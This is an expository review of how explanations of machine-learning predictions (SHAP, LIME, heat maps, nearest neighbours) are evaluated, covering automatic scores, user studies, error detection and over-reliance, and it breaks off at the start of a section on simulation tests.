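# Evaluating explanations of machine-learning predictions: general interpretability and usefulness in a particular task

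## What an explanation is and three ways to test one

Explainable machine learning tries to give people understandable reasons for a predictive model's output. It exists because the most accurate models, such as deep neural networks and large collections of decision trees, involve far more arithmetic than any person can follow, and because doctors, judges and fraud analysts now see such models' output when they make decisions. Researchers have produced many methods of explanation but have found it harder to establish whether a given explanation is good. "Good" may mean that the explanation describes the model correctly or that it helps somebody do a job better, and an explanation can meet one of these standards while failing the other.

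Most of these models are classifiers, programs that learn from labelled past cases how to sort new ones into classes, such as fraudulent and legitimate. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, imagine a doctor whose software predicts that a patient has the flu. The doctor, who also sees the patient, makes the decision, and the classifier only supports it.

Many classifiers also supply a confidence score, the model's estimate of how likely its prediction is to be right. With two classes, the score comes directly from the output. An output of 0.60 for flu is a prediction of flu with confidence 0.60, while 0.10 for flu is a prediction of no flu with confidence 0.90. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) observe in *How can I choose an explainer?* that people may well read scores this way without instruction, taking values near 0 or 1 as confident and values around 0.5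 as uncertain. If the score is well calibrated, about six in ten predictions with confidence 0.60 turn out right. The doctor therefore has a rough guide to which predictions to doubt before seeing any explanation, and an explanation has to improve on it.

A local explanation is an account of why a model made one particular prediction, and a global explanation is an account of how the model behaves in general. A doctor treating a patient wants a local explanation, while a hospital deciding whether to install the software has more use for a global one. For example, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for asthmatic patients than for others. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated asthmatics more aggressively. No single patient's prediction would have looked obviously wrong, but a hospital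 that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept asthmatics alive.

Developers can get an explanation in two ways. They can build a model simple enough to read, such as a short list of rules or a linear model that multiplies a few features by weights and adds the results. Or they can train whatever model predicts best and compute an explanation afterwards, which is called a post-hoc explanation. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) survey post-hoc methods for language models in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* and present arguments for and against them. Post-hoc methods don't affect the model's accuracy and adapt easily to new tasks. Critics reply that these methods can give false explanations, and that it may be unreasonable to expect an explanation from a model that wasn't designed to have one. The label "interpretable by design" also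 deserves suspicion, since someone still has to verify it.

### How SHAP and LIME work

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes feature attribution as an extremely popular kind of local explanation. Feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the prediction. SHAP and LIME are two widely used feature attribution methods.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on an idea from game theory. Lloyd Shapley had worked out in 1953 how to share a team's winnings among members who contribute unequally and in combination. In SHAP the features are the team and the model's output is the winnings. For any set of features S, let v(S) be the output one would expect from knowing only those features. The attribution for feature i is

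$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where F is the set of all features and |S| is the number of features in S. The square bracket is the change in expected output when feature i joins the features already known. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. So the attribution is an average: reveal the features one at a time, in every possible order, and record how much the expected output moves when i arrives.

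Suppose the flu classifier uses just two features, sneezing (A) and headache (B). With neither known, the expected output is 0.24, the average over all patients. It is 0.40 with A alone, 0.30 with B alone and 0.60 with both. Two features have two orderings, so each fraction is one half:

$$\phi_A=\tfrac12(0.40-0.24)+\tfrac12(0.60-0.30)=0.23$$

$$\phi_B=\tfrac12(0.30-0.24)+\tfrac12(0.60-0.40)=0.13$$

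The doctor would see sneezing at +0.23 and headache at +0.13. These two attributions sum to 0.36, the difference between the starting value of 0.24 and the output of 0.60.

That exact sum is one of three properties that Lundberg and Lee require. The second is that a feature missing from the case gets an attribution of zero. The third, consistency, is that a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are. They prove that, among attributions of this additive form, only Shapley values satisfy all three. The theorem's appeal partly explains SHAP's standing.

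*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorem makes Shapley values unique only after somebody has chosen v(S). "The expected output knowing only sneezing" could be an average over patients who sneeze, or an average over all patients with "sneezes" written into each record. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the first average and often approximate it by the second, which is harmless if the features are independent. Otherwise the two averages give different Shapley values, both of them correct. Suppose a model ignores sneezing, in a population where people who sneeze usually have headaches. The average over sneezing patients gives sneezing some of the credit because sneezing is evidence of headache, while the average over all patients gives it none.

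An average also hides how features combine. Lundberg and Lee use a toy sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only one of fever and cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. If an unknown symptom is treated as absent, the formula gives each symptom of the patient with both ½(5 − 0) + ½(2 − 5) = 1. Without the cough, this patient's score would rise from 2 to 5, but a reader who sees +1 beside "cough" will naturally suppose that it would fall.

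LIME computes attributions differently. It makes many altered copies of a case by randomly removing parts, such as words from a text or patches from a picture. It runs each copy through the model, then fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's usual way of weighting the copies does not produce Shapley values, but that a different weighting would.

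The Shapley formula does not use whether the patient actually has the flu. If the patient turns out to have a cold, sneezing still gets 0.23 and headache 0.13, and the sum is as exact as before. LIME's fitting procedure does not use the true answer either. An attribution can expose a wrong prediction only when the reader adds something, such as the knowledge that this patient sneezes every spring. Ribeiro and colleagues describe this mechanism, in which people can use their prior knowledge of the subject to accept or reject a prediction once they understand the reasoning behind it. The mechanism is plausible, but experiments are needed to show how often it works.

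### Three kinds of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts the possible tests of an explanation into three kinds, and later researchers have largely kept its terms.

An application-grounded evaluation has the intended users do the real task, or a close part of it. The experimenter measures how well they succeed, for example whether they identify errors better, discover new facts or discriminate less. Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples include doctors performing diagnoses, and a system that gives homework hints, judged by the student's score on a later test. The experimenter can also shorten the task, so that it takes less of the experts' time and more of them are willing to take part. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation from another person would have helped. This kind of evaluation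 takes a lot of time and effort, because experts are busy and the experiment needs careful design. They think it is the best choice whenever a researcher has a concrete application in mind, because it directly tests what the system is for.

Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people on a simplified task. Lay participants can do the task, so the pool is larger and the study costs less. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it when the target community is hard to reach, or when the question is general, such as which explanations people understand best under severe time pressure. Their example tasks include choosing the better of two explanations, predicting the model's output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation), and working out how an input would have to change for the model to give a different output. These are often proxy tasks, which are artificial and stand in for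 the decision the explanation is meant to support.

Ideally, they write, such a test would depend only on the quality of the explanation, regardless of whether the prediction is correct. That is sensible for a general test, but it leaves out whether the explanation helps someone whose job is to check predictions. A participant who predicts every output of the model, including its mistakes, gets a perfect score in forward simulation but may still accept every mistake.

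Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal measure as a proxy for the quality of an explanation, without involving people. The measure might be the number of features in the explanation or its fidelity, meaning how closely it reproduces the model's behaviour. Such tests mostly take computing time and don't need approval from an ethics board. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model or the measure, though they also allow them for immature methods and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical. A typical test would show that a new method gives sparser explanations than its rivals. They add in brackets that human experiments must already have shown sparsity to be an appropriate measure, a condition that is easy to skip. Jesus and colleagues complain that fidelity and similar qualities are desirable but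 provide little information about the actual benefit of an explanation in a real application.

The papers that introduced LIME and SHAP contain good examples of such tests. Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME without human participants. They trained classifiers of product reviews that could use at most ten features for any prediction, so they knew which features an explanation should identify. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of them. In a second test, with simulated users, they marked a quarter of the features at random as untrustworthy and labelled a prediction untrustworthy if it changed when those features were removed. A simulated user with LIME's explanations matched these labels better than one with explanations from any of three other methods. The labels recorded only whether a prediction depended on the marked features, so a prediction labelled trustworthy could still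 be wrong.

Their experiments with people concerned whole models. In one, crowd workers compared two classifiers that sorted texts into Christian and atheist. One scored higher on the original test data (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on a fresh collection of websites (57.3% against 69.0%), because it relied on email headers and authors' names. Most participants who saw explanations picked the classifier that generalised better. In another experiment, 27 graduate students looked at the output of a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ten trusted it before seeing explanations, and three did afterwards. This is decent evidence that explanations can expose a badly broken model, although Ribeiro and colleagues had broken it on purpose, and the same students answered the same questions twice, with no comparison group. The experiments did not test the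 situation in the paper's opening example, where a doctor has to accept or reject a single prediction from a model that usually works.

Lundberg and Lee started from a different premise, that a good explanation should match one from a person who understands the model. They asked crowd workers to divide the credit for simple outcomes, such as the sickness score, among the inputs, but did not give them a decision to make. SHAP agreed with the workers much more closely than LIME or a third method did.

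### From general scores to real tasks

Doshi-Velez and Kim call it essential that the three kinds of test inform each other. The needs of real tasks should shape the simplified tasks, and scores on formal measures should reflect performance in real settings. Without those links, a functionally-grounded score has no known bearing on anyone's work. Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask that the claim match the test. A claim of better diagnosis requires a test of diagnosis, while counting features is enough to support a claim that a model is sparser.

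To build the links they propose a matrix. Each row is a real task, each column is a method, and each entry records how well people performed that task with that method. One entry might hold how well a decision tree of depth less than four helped doctors to identify pneumonia patients under thirty. With enough entries, a statistician could look for a small number of hidden properties that account for the pattern, much as a film recommendation service does with viewers and films. In symbols, the performance of method m on task t is approximately

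$$P_{tm}\approx\sum_k a_{tk}\,b_{mk}$$

where $b_{mk}$ is how much method m has of property k and $a_{tk}$ is how much task t depends on it.

Doshi-Velez and Kim guess at what the properties are. For tasks, they suggest time pressure, the user's expertise and whether the question is local or global. Preventing medical errors at the bedside might then resemble moderating social media, since both require a quick decision about one case, unlike a scientist's unhurried study of a genetic dataset. For methods, they suggest the number and type of units in an explanation and how they fit together. If these guesses were right, researchers could use the matrix to predict which method to try on a new task.

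Filling it in is difficult because, as they admit, every entry requires an experiment in a real application. In the meantime, they hope to explore the hidden properties with cheaper human-grounded tests. In *Explanation from Specification*, Naik and Turán (2020) suggest instead finding out from users what sort of explanation they require, then designing a method to produce it. They expect this to be feasible in forensic, medical and scientific work, where users already have a rough idea of what they would accept as an explanation.

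Lipton's critique of the word "interpretability" is the best reason to doubt that a single number can measure how interpretable a method is. He argues that people who ask for interpretability want different things: grounds for trust, clues to causes, assurance that a model will still work when conditions change, useful information for a decision, or a check on fairness. They also point to different properties. A model might be transparent because a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, because each of its parts has an intuitive meaning, or because its training provably converges. A post-hoc explanation may be useful without making the model transparent in any of these senses.

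The old claim that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks depends on what interpretable means. Linear models are better if it means having provable guarantees about training. But nobody can work through a linear model with thousands of features, and a compact neural network may be easier. If engineers have processed the features heavily to make the linear model competitive, its parts may mean little to a reader, whereas the neural network works on raw inputs that people recognise. Even a readable weight depends on which other features the model includes. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy and weak immunity.

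This argument about meanings doesn't quite settle the practical question, because distinct qualities can still be correlated. If the methods that scored well on fidelity also helped doctors and fraud analysts, fidelity would be a good enough guide for buyers whatever "interpretability" meant. In terms of the matrix, this would be the case where usefulness in every task depended only on a single hidden property k and increased with it. The methods would then rank in the same order in every row. If two or more properties matter, and tasks weigh them differently, the order can change from row to row, and then no single score can rank the methods correctly in every row. We can tell which case holds only from the entries. Lipton similarly advises anyone who proposes a post-hoc explanation to fix a clear objective and produce evidence that the explanation achieves it. He also warns that developers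 who tune explanations to please people may, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading ones.

### Isolating the effect of the explanation

Even a test with real users on a real task can make an explanation seem more useful than it is. When a hospital installs a classifier with explanations, its doctors receive a prediction, a score and an explanation together. If they then do better, the prediction alone may account for the improvement.

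Jesus and colleagues therefore recommend at least three conditions, or arms. In one arm people see only the data about the case. In another they see the data and the model's score. In the last they see the data, the score and the explanation. Writing P for performance in each arm,

$$P_{\text{expl}}-P_{\text{data}}=(P_{\text{score}}-P_{\text{data}})+(P_{\text{expl}}-P_{\text{score}})$$

The final bracket is the incremental effect, the change in performance when an explanation is added for people who already see the data and the score. Suppose people's accuracy is 70% with the data alone, 80% with the score as well, and 78% with the explanation too. Comparing the full system with the data alone shows an improvement of eight percentage points, but this combines a ten-point gain from the score with a two-point loss from the explanation.

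Researchers have made this mistake. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which five anaesthesiologists used recorded data from operations to judge the risk that a patient's blood oxygen would fall too low. They judged better with a system that supplied predictions and SHAP explanations than with their own expertise alone. But the experiment did not test the predictions without the explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that it gave compelling evidence for the system but none for the explanations. The anaesthesiologists might have judged just as well with only the predictions, especially since adding SHAP brought no measurable improvement in one experiment on checking alerts.

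The data-only arm is still needed to tell whether the model was worth consulting. The comparison between the last two arms can mislead, because an extra panel on the screen might make people slow down and think, whatever it contains. To control for this, Amarasinghe and colleagues added explanations that served as placebos to a fraud-detection experiment. One arm listed randomly chosen features, and another listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of a transaction. Any benefit that remains with these substitutes doesn't come from the content of the explanation.

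The order of the stages can also affect the results. With only three professional analysts available, Amarasinghe and colleagues could not assign different people to different arms, so they assigned transactions at random and ran the stages in sequence, with data first, then scores, then explanations. The analysts had therefore had plenty of practice before they saw any explanations. In a sequence like this, some of the incremental effect may come from practice or boredom.

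### Accuracy, over-reliance and error detection

An experimenter who has the right comparison groups must still choose which outcome to measure. The usual choice is overall accuracy, which can hide the outcome that matters most.

In *Explain to Decide*, a review of studies of AI-assisted human decisions, Rogha (2023) notes that people unfamiliar with the uncertainty of a model's predictions may rely on them too much or too little. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong prediction. Its complement, error detection, is the share of wrong predictions that a person rejects or corrects. Under-reliance is rejecting a correct prediction.

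Suppose a classifier makes 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a person accepts or rejects each one. If there are only two possible answers, the person reaches the right decision by rejecting a wrong recommendation.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 70 | 78 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 20) | 10 | 4 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 80 | 82 |
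| Error detection | 50% | 20% |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, so a paper could truthfully report that explanations improved decisions, even though the person now catches a fifth of the model's errors instead of half. This can happen because 80 of every 100 recommendations are right and only 20 are wrong. The person accepts eight more of the right ones, which is a tenth of them, and six more of the wrong ones, which is nearly a third. The more accurate the model, the greater the imbalance between right and wrong recommendations.

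The person accepted 80 recommendations without explanations and 94 with them. The share of right recommendations they accepted rose from 87.5% to 97.5%, while the share of wrong ones rose from 50% to 80%. The gap between these shares fell from 37.5 percentage points to 17.5, so by this measure the person became less than half as good at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Their accuracy rose because they agreed more often with a model that is usually right. Accepting every recommendation without looking would have given an accuracy of 80%.

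So 82% is slightly better than the model alone. Rogha's review describes the goal of such partnerships as complementary performance, in which person and model together do better than either would separately. To know whether the 82% qualifies, we would also need to know how accurate the person is working from the data alone. Lipton explains that any such advantage has to come from people catching the model's failures on cases that people get right. Human supervision may always be worth having if the model fails on such cases, but if it fails on the same cases that people find hard, handing control to it is not expected to make the results worse.

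The explanations in this example lead the person to make eight fewer wrongful rejections but six more wrongful acceptances. They do more good than harm only if a wrongful acceptance is less than one and a third times as bad as a wrongful rejection. For an online shop, a wrongful acceptance might mean shipping goods to a thief, and a wrongful rejection might mean turning away a customer who then pays with another card.

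## Image heat maps: automatic scores and usefulness to people

A heat map is a feature attribution for an image, with colour marking the regions that contributed most to the prediction. The people who use heat maps include clinicians looking at scans and inspectors on factory lines. Researchers usually evaluate heat maps without measuring how often people accept or reject predictions. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) complained that hundreds of papers had proposed, discussed or used feature attribution, but most of the methods had been evaluated only with automatic scores.

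### Deleting and inserting pixels

The deletion score needs an image, a classifier and a heat map that ranks the pixels. A program removes the highest-ranked pixels, runs the classifier again and records the new probability of the class. It then removes the next batch, and carries on until nothing is left. If p(t) is the probability after the top fraction t of the pixels has gone, the score is the area under the curve:

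$$\text{deletion}=\int_0^1 p(t)\,dt$$

A lower deletion score is better, because the probability should drop early if the top pixels matter. For the insertion score, the program starts with an empty image and adds pixels in order of importance, so a larger area is better.

Suppose a photograph has four equal patches and the classifier gives "goldfish" a probability of 0.90. Removing the patches in one heat map's order lowers the probability to 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and finally 0.05, for a deletion score of about 0.29. Removing them in a second heat map's order lowers it to 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.05, for a worse score of about 0.54.

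*RISE* (2018), which proposed both scores, argues that they reduce the need for large-scale human evaluation and assess causal explanations better because they don't involve people. This argument has some merit. Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf classifier relied on snow, and a deletion test would give a good score to a heat map that marked the snow, regardless of how people identify wolves.

Removing a pixel means replacing it with something else, and a photograph with a grey hole may be unlike anything in the training data. The probability might then fall because of the hole and not because the fish is missing. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) varied the replacement image and found that both the scores and the heat maps produced by RISE changed. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of methods under deletion and insertion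 is also highly sensitive to the replacement. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a breast MRI case study, found that results are also sensitive to the size of the pieces removed and to whether the program tracks the predicted class or the true one. The choice of class matters for studying errors, since the two classes differ exactly when the model is wrong.

Researchers have also begun to train attribution methods directly on the scores, as *Learn to Rank* (2026) does with deletion and insertion. This is a sensible way to find influential pixels, but a good deletion score is weaker evidence when the method was trained on that score.

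### Overlap with the labelled object

Overlap scores compare the heat map with a box that a person has drawn around the object. Nguyen and colleagues used three of them. The pointing game counts a hit if the hottest point of the map lies inside the box. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area that the marked region M and the box B share by the area that they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|M\cap B|}{|M\cup B|}$$

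The third, weakly supervised localisation, puts a box around the marked region and counts a success if this box and the human-drawn box have an IoU above 0.5. Suppose the marked region is a rectangle of 60 squares, 40 of which fall inside a human box of 100 squares. The IoU is 40/120, or 0.33, so the map fails. It would still score a hit in the pointing game if its hottest point lay inside the human box.

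All three scores assume that the model relies on the object. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that a network may use different features than people would, and we then wrongly accept a heat map because it matches our own idea of the answer. An accurate heat map for the wolf classifier would mark the snow and score badly on overlap with the wolf.

### The randomisation test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether a heat map depends on the model at all. They replaced a neural network's learned parameters with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back until the whole network was random, and recomputed the heat maps at each stage. In separate runs they randomised only one layer at a time. They then measured how similar the new maps were to the originals.

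In their second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right, which it could do only by memorising them. Then they compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a method gives much the same map for both networks, it cannot be explaining the relationship between images and labels.

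Plain gradient maps and GradCAM clearly passed, because their maps changed substantially. A plain gradient map shows how much a tiny change in each pixel would move the score for a class, while GradCAM builds a coarse heat map from the network's last convolutional layer. Two other methods failed: guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, and Guided GradCAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's maps by GradCAM's. On the parameter test, the maps from both failing methods did not change, however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomised.

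Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the total by the difference between the two images. After several stages of randomisation, a viewer could still make out the photographed bird in the heat map. But randomisation had scrambled the signs of the map's values, and the rank correlation that took signs into account dropped to zero almost immediately. The bird stayed visible partly because of the multiplication. Wherever the real image matches the blank one, the product is zero for any model, so the picture's shape remains visible in the map.

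A heat map that looks the same after the model has lost everything it learned can't help anyone debug that model. Adebayo and colleagues compare methods that fail this test to an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that outlines objects without any model or training data. Its output looks very much like some heat maps, and a person can easily mistake an outline of a dog for the reason a network classified the image as "dog". Passing the test shows only that a heat map responds to the model, and the map may still mark the wrong pixels.

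The failures are also open to some dispute, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps (2021)* found that the outcome of the parameter test depends on the images. Guided backpropagation passed when the pictures contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. This may be because, in a picture with a single object, a good explanation and a mere outline would both highlight that object.

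### Disagreement among the scores

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that the methods that failed the randomisation test had performed very well on other automatic scores. Similarly, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports earlier findings that the method ranked highest by one score was often ranked lowest by another. It advises researchers to publish several scores and any disagreements between them.

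*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes the same problem for single predictions, where different criteria can rank the same two explanations differently. Two of its criteria are sufficiency, which measures how well the prediction holds up when we keep only the marked parts, and comprehensiveness, which measures how much it changes when we remove them. For example, a photograph might show two goldfish. If one heat map marks a single fish, keeping only that fish preserves the prediction, but so does removing it, because the other fish remains. If a second map marks both heads, removing them might destroy the prediction, but the heads alone might not be enough to produce it. The first map is then better on sufficiency and the second on comprehensiveness, even though both scores are working as intended.

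*XAI-Units (2025)* gives one reason such disputes are hard to settle. The true attributions are usually unknown, so the scores only roughly indicate how methods compare. There is less evidence, and it is older, on which score, if any, correlates with success at a real task.

### People checking an image classifier

Nguyen and colleagues showed 320 lay participants photographs with a classifier's label and confidence score, and asked them to decide whether each label was right. Half of the participants worked on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 everyday and natural categories, and the others on Stanford Dogs, which has 120 breeds. The classifier was ResNet-34, a common image network that is 73% accurate on ImageNet.

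For each collection, the experimenters chose 150 photographs that the classifier got right, 150 that it got wrong, and 150 adversarial images, which they had altered slightly to make it fail. They assigned each participant to one of five groups. One group saw only the label and score. Two others also saw a heat map, one from GradCAM and the other from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the predicted class. A fourth saw the label and score with something close to a placebo, a heat map from a separate program that highlights the most prominent object without using the classifier. The last group saw three nearest neighbours, the training images from the predicted class that the network represented most similarly to the photograph.

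On unaltered photographs, half of which the classifier had labelled correctly, the results were:

| Shown with the label and score | ImageNet: right labels accepted | ImageNet: wrong labels rejected | Dogs: right labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 85.6% | 60.8% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| GradCAM | 89.1% | 59.4% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 86.7% | 60.3% | 79.0% | 32.5% |
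| Prominent object | 83.8% | 60.4% | 71.2% | 46.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 89.3% | 63.3% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

None of the heat maps improved error detection on ImageNet. On dog images, error detection was lower with the two maps that explained the classifier, by nine percentage points for Extremal Perturbation. It was highest with the map that ignored the classifier, but participants who saw that map also rejected more correct labels. Each arm had only 30 to 35 people, so differences of one or two percentage points are weak evidence of a real effect.

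Nguyen and colleagues also estimated overall accuracy if each kind of unaltered photograph appeared as often as in the original collections, where most labels are right. They compared the teams with an automatic rule that accepts any label whose confidence exceeds a fixed threshold. On ImageNet, the rule scored 80.8%, people with only the confidence score reached 84.8%, and people with heat maps reached up to 88.8%. The gain over the rule was roughly six to eight points for all three kinds of heat map, including the one unconnected to the classifier, so some of the benefit seems to have come from something other than an explanation of the model.

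The rule scored 81.1% on dogs, and only the team with nearest neighbours did better, at 82.9%. But on the experiment's own mix of labels, two-thirds of which were wrong, nearest neighbours significantly reduced accuracy on dogs, from 61.7% to 57.2%. The same explanation therefore looks helpful when the classifier is usually right and harmful when it is usually wrong. People who saw it accepted more correct labels and more incorrect ones.

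Nearest neighbours did better on ImageNet, where they raised accuracy on the full mixture from 72.4% to 76.1%; with GradCAM it was 72.6%. Nguyen and colleagues explain convincingly that a heat map often marks the main object whether the label is right or wrong. If the classifier calls a bee-eater a lorikeet, we can't identify the bird from a warm patch over it, but we can see from three photographs of real lorikeets that the plumage is different. Lay people can't make such a comparison between two nearly identical dog breeds.

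Researchers in machine learning and computer vision also did better with nearest neighbours, averaging 76.7% compared with 68.0% with GradCAM. But that experiment had only 11 participants, five in one group and six in the other, and no group without explanations.

Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether overlap scores predicted how well people did. For GradCAM on ImageNet, the correlation between a heat map's score and human accuracy on that image was 0.22 for IoU, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for localisation. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. For GradCAM on dogs, and for Extremal Perturbation on both collections, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

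These figures are good evidence against treating overlap as a substitute for a test with people, though they don't establish that the true relationship is zero. Only about two people saw each combination of image and explanation, so the measure of human accuracy on each image was very noisy, and noise pushes correlations towards zero. The calculation also covered only photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, so it can show whether better overlap helps people accept correct labels but not whether it helps them detect errors. Nguyen and colleagues did not test deletion or insertion in this way.

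### Cues that nobody suspects

Heat maps may be better suited to exposing a model that has learned a shortcut than to checking single predictions. The wolf and husky experiment suggests this, but the shortcut there was snow, which is easy to see and to recognise as irrelevant. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined what happens when the user does not know what to look for.

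They planted shortcuts in three sets of images: hand X-rays for estimating bone age, knee X-rays for grading arthritis, and photographs of dogs. In the bone-age task, for example, they put a hospital tag on every training X-ray from the pre-puberty class. The other shortcuts were a striped pattern and a blurred background. To confirm that a model had learned a shortcut, they added the cue to images that the model had put in other classes and counted how often its prediction switched to the class associated with the cue. They called a model spurious if its predictions switched more than 85% of the time and normal if they switched less than 10% of the time.

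Since they knew the cue, they also knew that a correct heat map for a spurious model should mark only the cue. They measured how similar the actual maps were to this ideal, on a scale where 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. For the tag on hand X-rays, plain gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image) scored 0.65 to 0.67. Guided backpropagation scored 0.81, which is surprising because it had failed the randomisation test. For the blurred background, all four methods scored 0.21 or less.

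False alarms explain the surprising result. When Adebayo and colleagues gave tagged X-rays to a normal model, which did not use the tag, the heat maps still resembled the ideal map for a model that relied on it. The similarity was 0.61 for guided backpropagation and 0.46 to 0.56 for the other methods. A method that highlights a conspicuous tag regardless of the model will score well whenever the model does rely on the tag.

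An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the heat maps of spurious and normal models on such images and concluded that the maps would not reveal the problem. For guided backpropagation, the maps were very similar, at 0.75. For the other methods, the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by their own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But the engineer has no second model to compare with, and a heat map can't mark a tag that isn't in the image. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS) (2022)* proposes another way of comparing explanations from spurious and normal models, and argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. If so, those explanations contain a signal, but a person with a single model would still have to notice it.

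Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some received a warning about possible spurious cues. Without the warning, the median rating for a model that relied on spurious cues was 4 among people who saw only predictions and 3 among people who saw any of three kinds of explanation. Participants who saw SmoothGrad heat maps rated a normal model 4, so they were a little warier of the spurious model but didn't reject it.

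With the warning, the median for spurious models was 3 with heat maps and 2 with TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept for which the user supplies example images. Only the TCAV group rejected the spurious model. A heat map can help users confirm a suspicion they already have, provided they compute the map for an image that contains the suspected cue and for the class associated with that cue.

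### What the automatic scores are good for

*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) defends automatic tests as a foundation for the other kinds of evaluation, because they allow rapid comparison of a growing number of methods. It compares three types of explanation, each produced by three techniques, on two text datasets and two language models. The same comparison with people would have been very expensive.

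Automatic tests are inexpensive and repeatable, although two laboratories will get the same ranking only if they agree on details such as what replaces a deleted pixel. The best argument for these tests is that they can rule methods out. A computation in 2018 showed that guided backpropagation was insensitive to the model, so a developer could have learned to distrust it without recruiting anybody. Four years later, the same method produced the most false alarms about hospital tags.

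Good automatic scores do not show that a method will help people. GradCAM passed the randomisation test and often got competitive overlap scores, but it did not improve error detection for participants in Nguyen and colleagues' study. Plain gradients also passed, but the researchers dropped them after a pilot study, along with integrated gradients and SHAP, because the maps were too noisy to be useful. These scores are best used to discard bad methods before testing the rest with people.

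Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that the problem starts earlier, with methods that have no stated purpose by which to judge their correctness. They want researchers to formally define the problem an explanation should solve, derive criteria for correctness from that definition, and test methods on data where the right answer is known.

Their main example is a suppressor variable, a feature that has no statistical association with the outcome but helps the model remove irrelevant variation from another feature. Suppose a disease raises blood pressure, and normal blood pressure rises with age, but the disease is equally common at all ages. A good model will subtract the normal pressure for the patient's age from the measured pressure. SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and several other methods can give age a non-zero attribution as a result.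 A doctor who knows that age is unrelated to the disease might therefore dismiss a sound prediction. In photographs, lighting or weather could be suppressor variables.

A more faithful attribution would not fix this, because the model does use age in its calculation. The attribution is fine for an engineer who wants to know how the output was computed, but it misleads the doctor unless somebody explains the correction.

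A formal standard for checking predictions would need to take into account whether the prediction is right, and deletion, insertion and the randomisation test do not. It would also need to account for what the user knows. Seeing three photographs helped people recognise a mislabelled bee-eater but made them more likely to accept the wrong breed of dog.

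## Predicting a model's output from its explanation

Someone who understands how a model works should be able to predict what it will do. Simulation tests measure whether an explanation gives people this ability. Unlike deletion and overlap scores, these tests need a reader, and they can compare very different kinds of explanation because they measure only how many of the model's outputs the reader predicts correctly.

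Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, use two procedures. In forward simulation, a participant sees a new input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees an input and the model's output for it, then predicts the output for an edited version of the input. With a flu classifier, a forward question would describe a new patient, while a counterfactual question might ask how the prediction for a known patient would change without the headache. In both cases the effect of the explanation is

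$$\text{gain}=A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}$$

where A is the share of the model's outputs that participants predict correctly, with or without explanations.

### Scoring well without understanding the model

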